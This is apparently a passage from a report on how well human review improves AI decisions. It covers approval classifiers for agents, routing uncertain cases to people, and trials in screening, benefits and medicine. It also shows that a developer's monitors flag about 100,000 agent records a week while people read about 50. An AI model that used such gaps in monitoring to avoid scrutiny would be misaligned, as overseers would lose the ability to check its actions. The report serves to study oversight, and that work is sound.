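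In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also cited data from real use, where serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the classifier. If users chose between the two, they may have been doing different work, which would make this comparison less reliable than the test. Anthropic also benefits commercially from agents that run without interruption. But the number of requests is the most likely explanation for the fall in people's performance over a session, unless the later commands were harder to recognise.

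Routing applies the same idea to other work by sending people only the cases that seem most likely to need them. In the example of 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, reviewers who examined 90% of the outputs and caught 60% of the errors they saw corrected 108. Suppose the AI system instead marks 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these contain 120 of the errors. Reviewers with more time for each output might catch 90% of those errors, which is also 108. If they still wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs they see, they would introduce about 18 new errors instead of 176, because they see far fewer correct outputs.

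The other 80 errors in this example reach the public without review, because the AI was confidently wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a way to limit this danger in an American food assistance programme. People check the cases that the AI flags, and some unflagged cases still get an ordinary review, which can catch errors the AI missed. The human check of flagged cases is then the weak point, because those cases get no second look. If the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those, the flags alone would remove 64% of detectable errors. These rates are assumptions, so the simulation shows how such a system could fail but not how well a real one would work.

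In the Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan. This approach required about 44% fewer readings and found more cancers than the usual programme. It was a cautious form of routing, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. It also sorted scans by the risk of cancer rather than by the AI's uncertainty about its answer.

AI developers rely on routing much more heavily. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human attention, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them at that pace. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but routing saves time only while people can keep up with the difficult cases.

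### When a person adds anything to a stronger AI

Even improved review may be worse than no review if the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. In 2024 Vaccaro and co-authors combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually lowered its performance. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while people and AI tended to do better together when creating content.

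These experiments mostly tested weaker AI than organisations use now, and not all of them gave reviewers good support. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple kinds of support with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy. In the other experiment, people checked the model's claims online, some with a research plan from the model. With or without the plan, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

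Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people using an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model does not, which becomes rarer as models improve.

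Medical trials suggest that how the work is arranged also matters. GPT-4 barely helped doctors diagnose written cases, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors used it on patient care tasks in which information arrived in stages. Neither result shows that doctors using the model did better than the model would have done alone.

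For a yes-or-no decision, an organisation can test this by checking how many of the reviewers' overrides are right. Review makes the AI's decisions more accurate only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example of the blind second review, only 120 of the 300 overrides were right, so the reviewers made the results worse even though they caught more than half of the errors. The experts in *EduPanel* would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong more than about 18% of the time, assuming they overrode every rating they disagreed with and every override of a wrong rating corrected it.

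The share of overrides that must be right is lower where missed errors are more serious than false overrides. A hospital that accepts two false overrides for each error caught needs only a third of its overrides to be right. An organisation could also allow overrides only when the reviewer has information the AI lacked, such as something a patient said during the appointment. It would have to repeat the test after each major update to the AI, because the new version may already have that information or make different mistakes.
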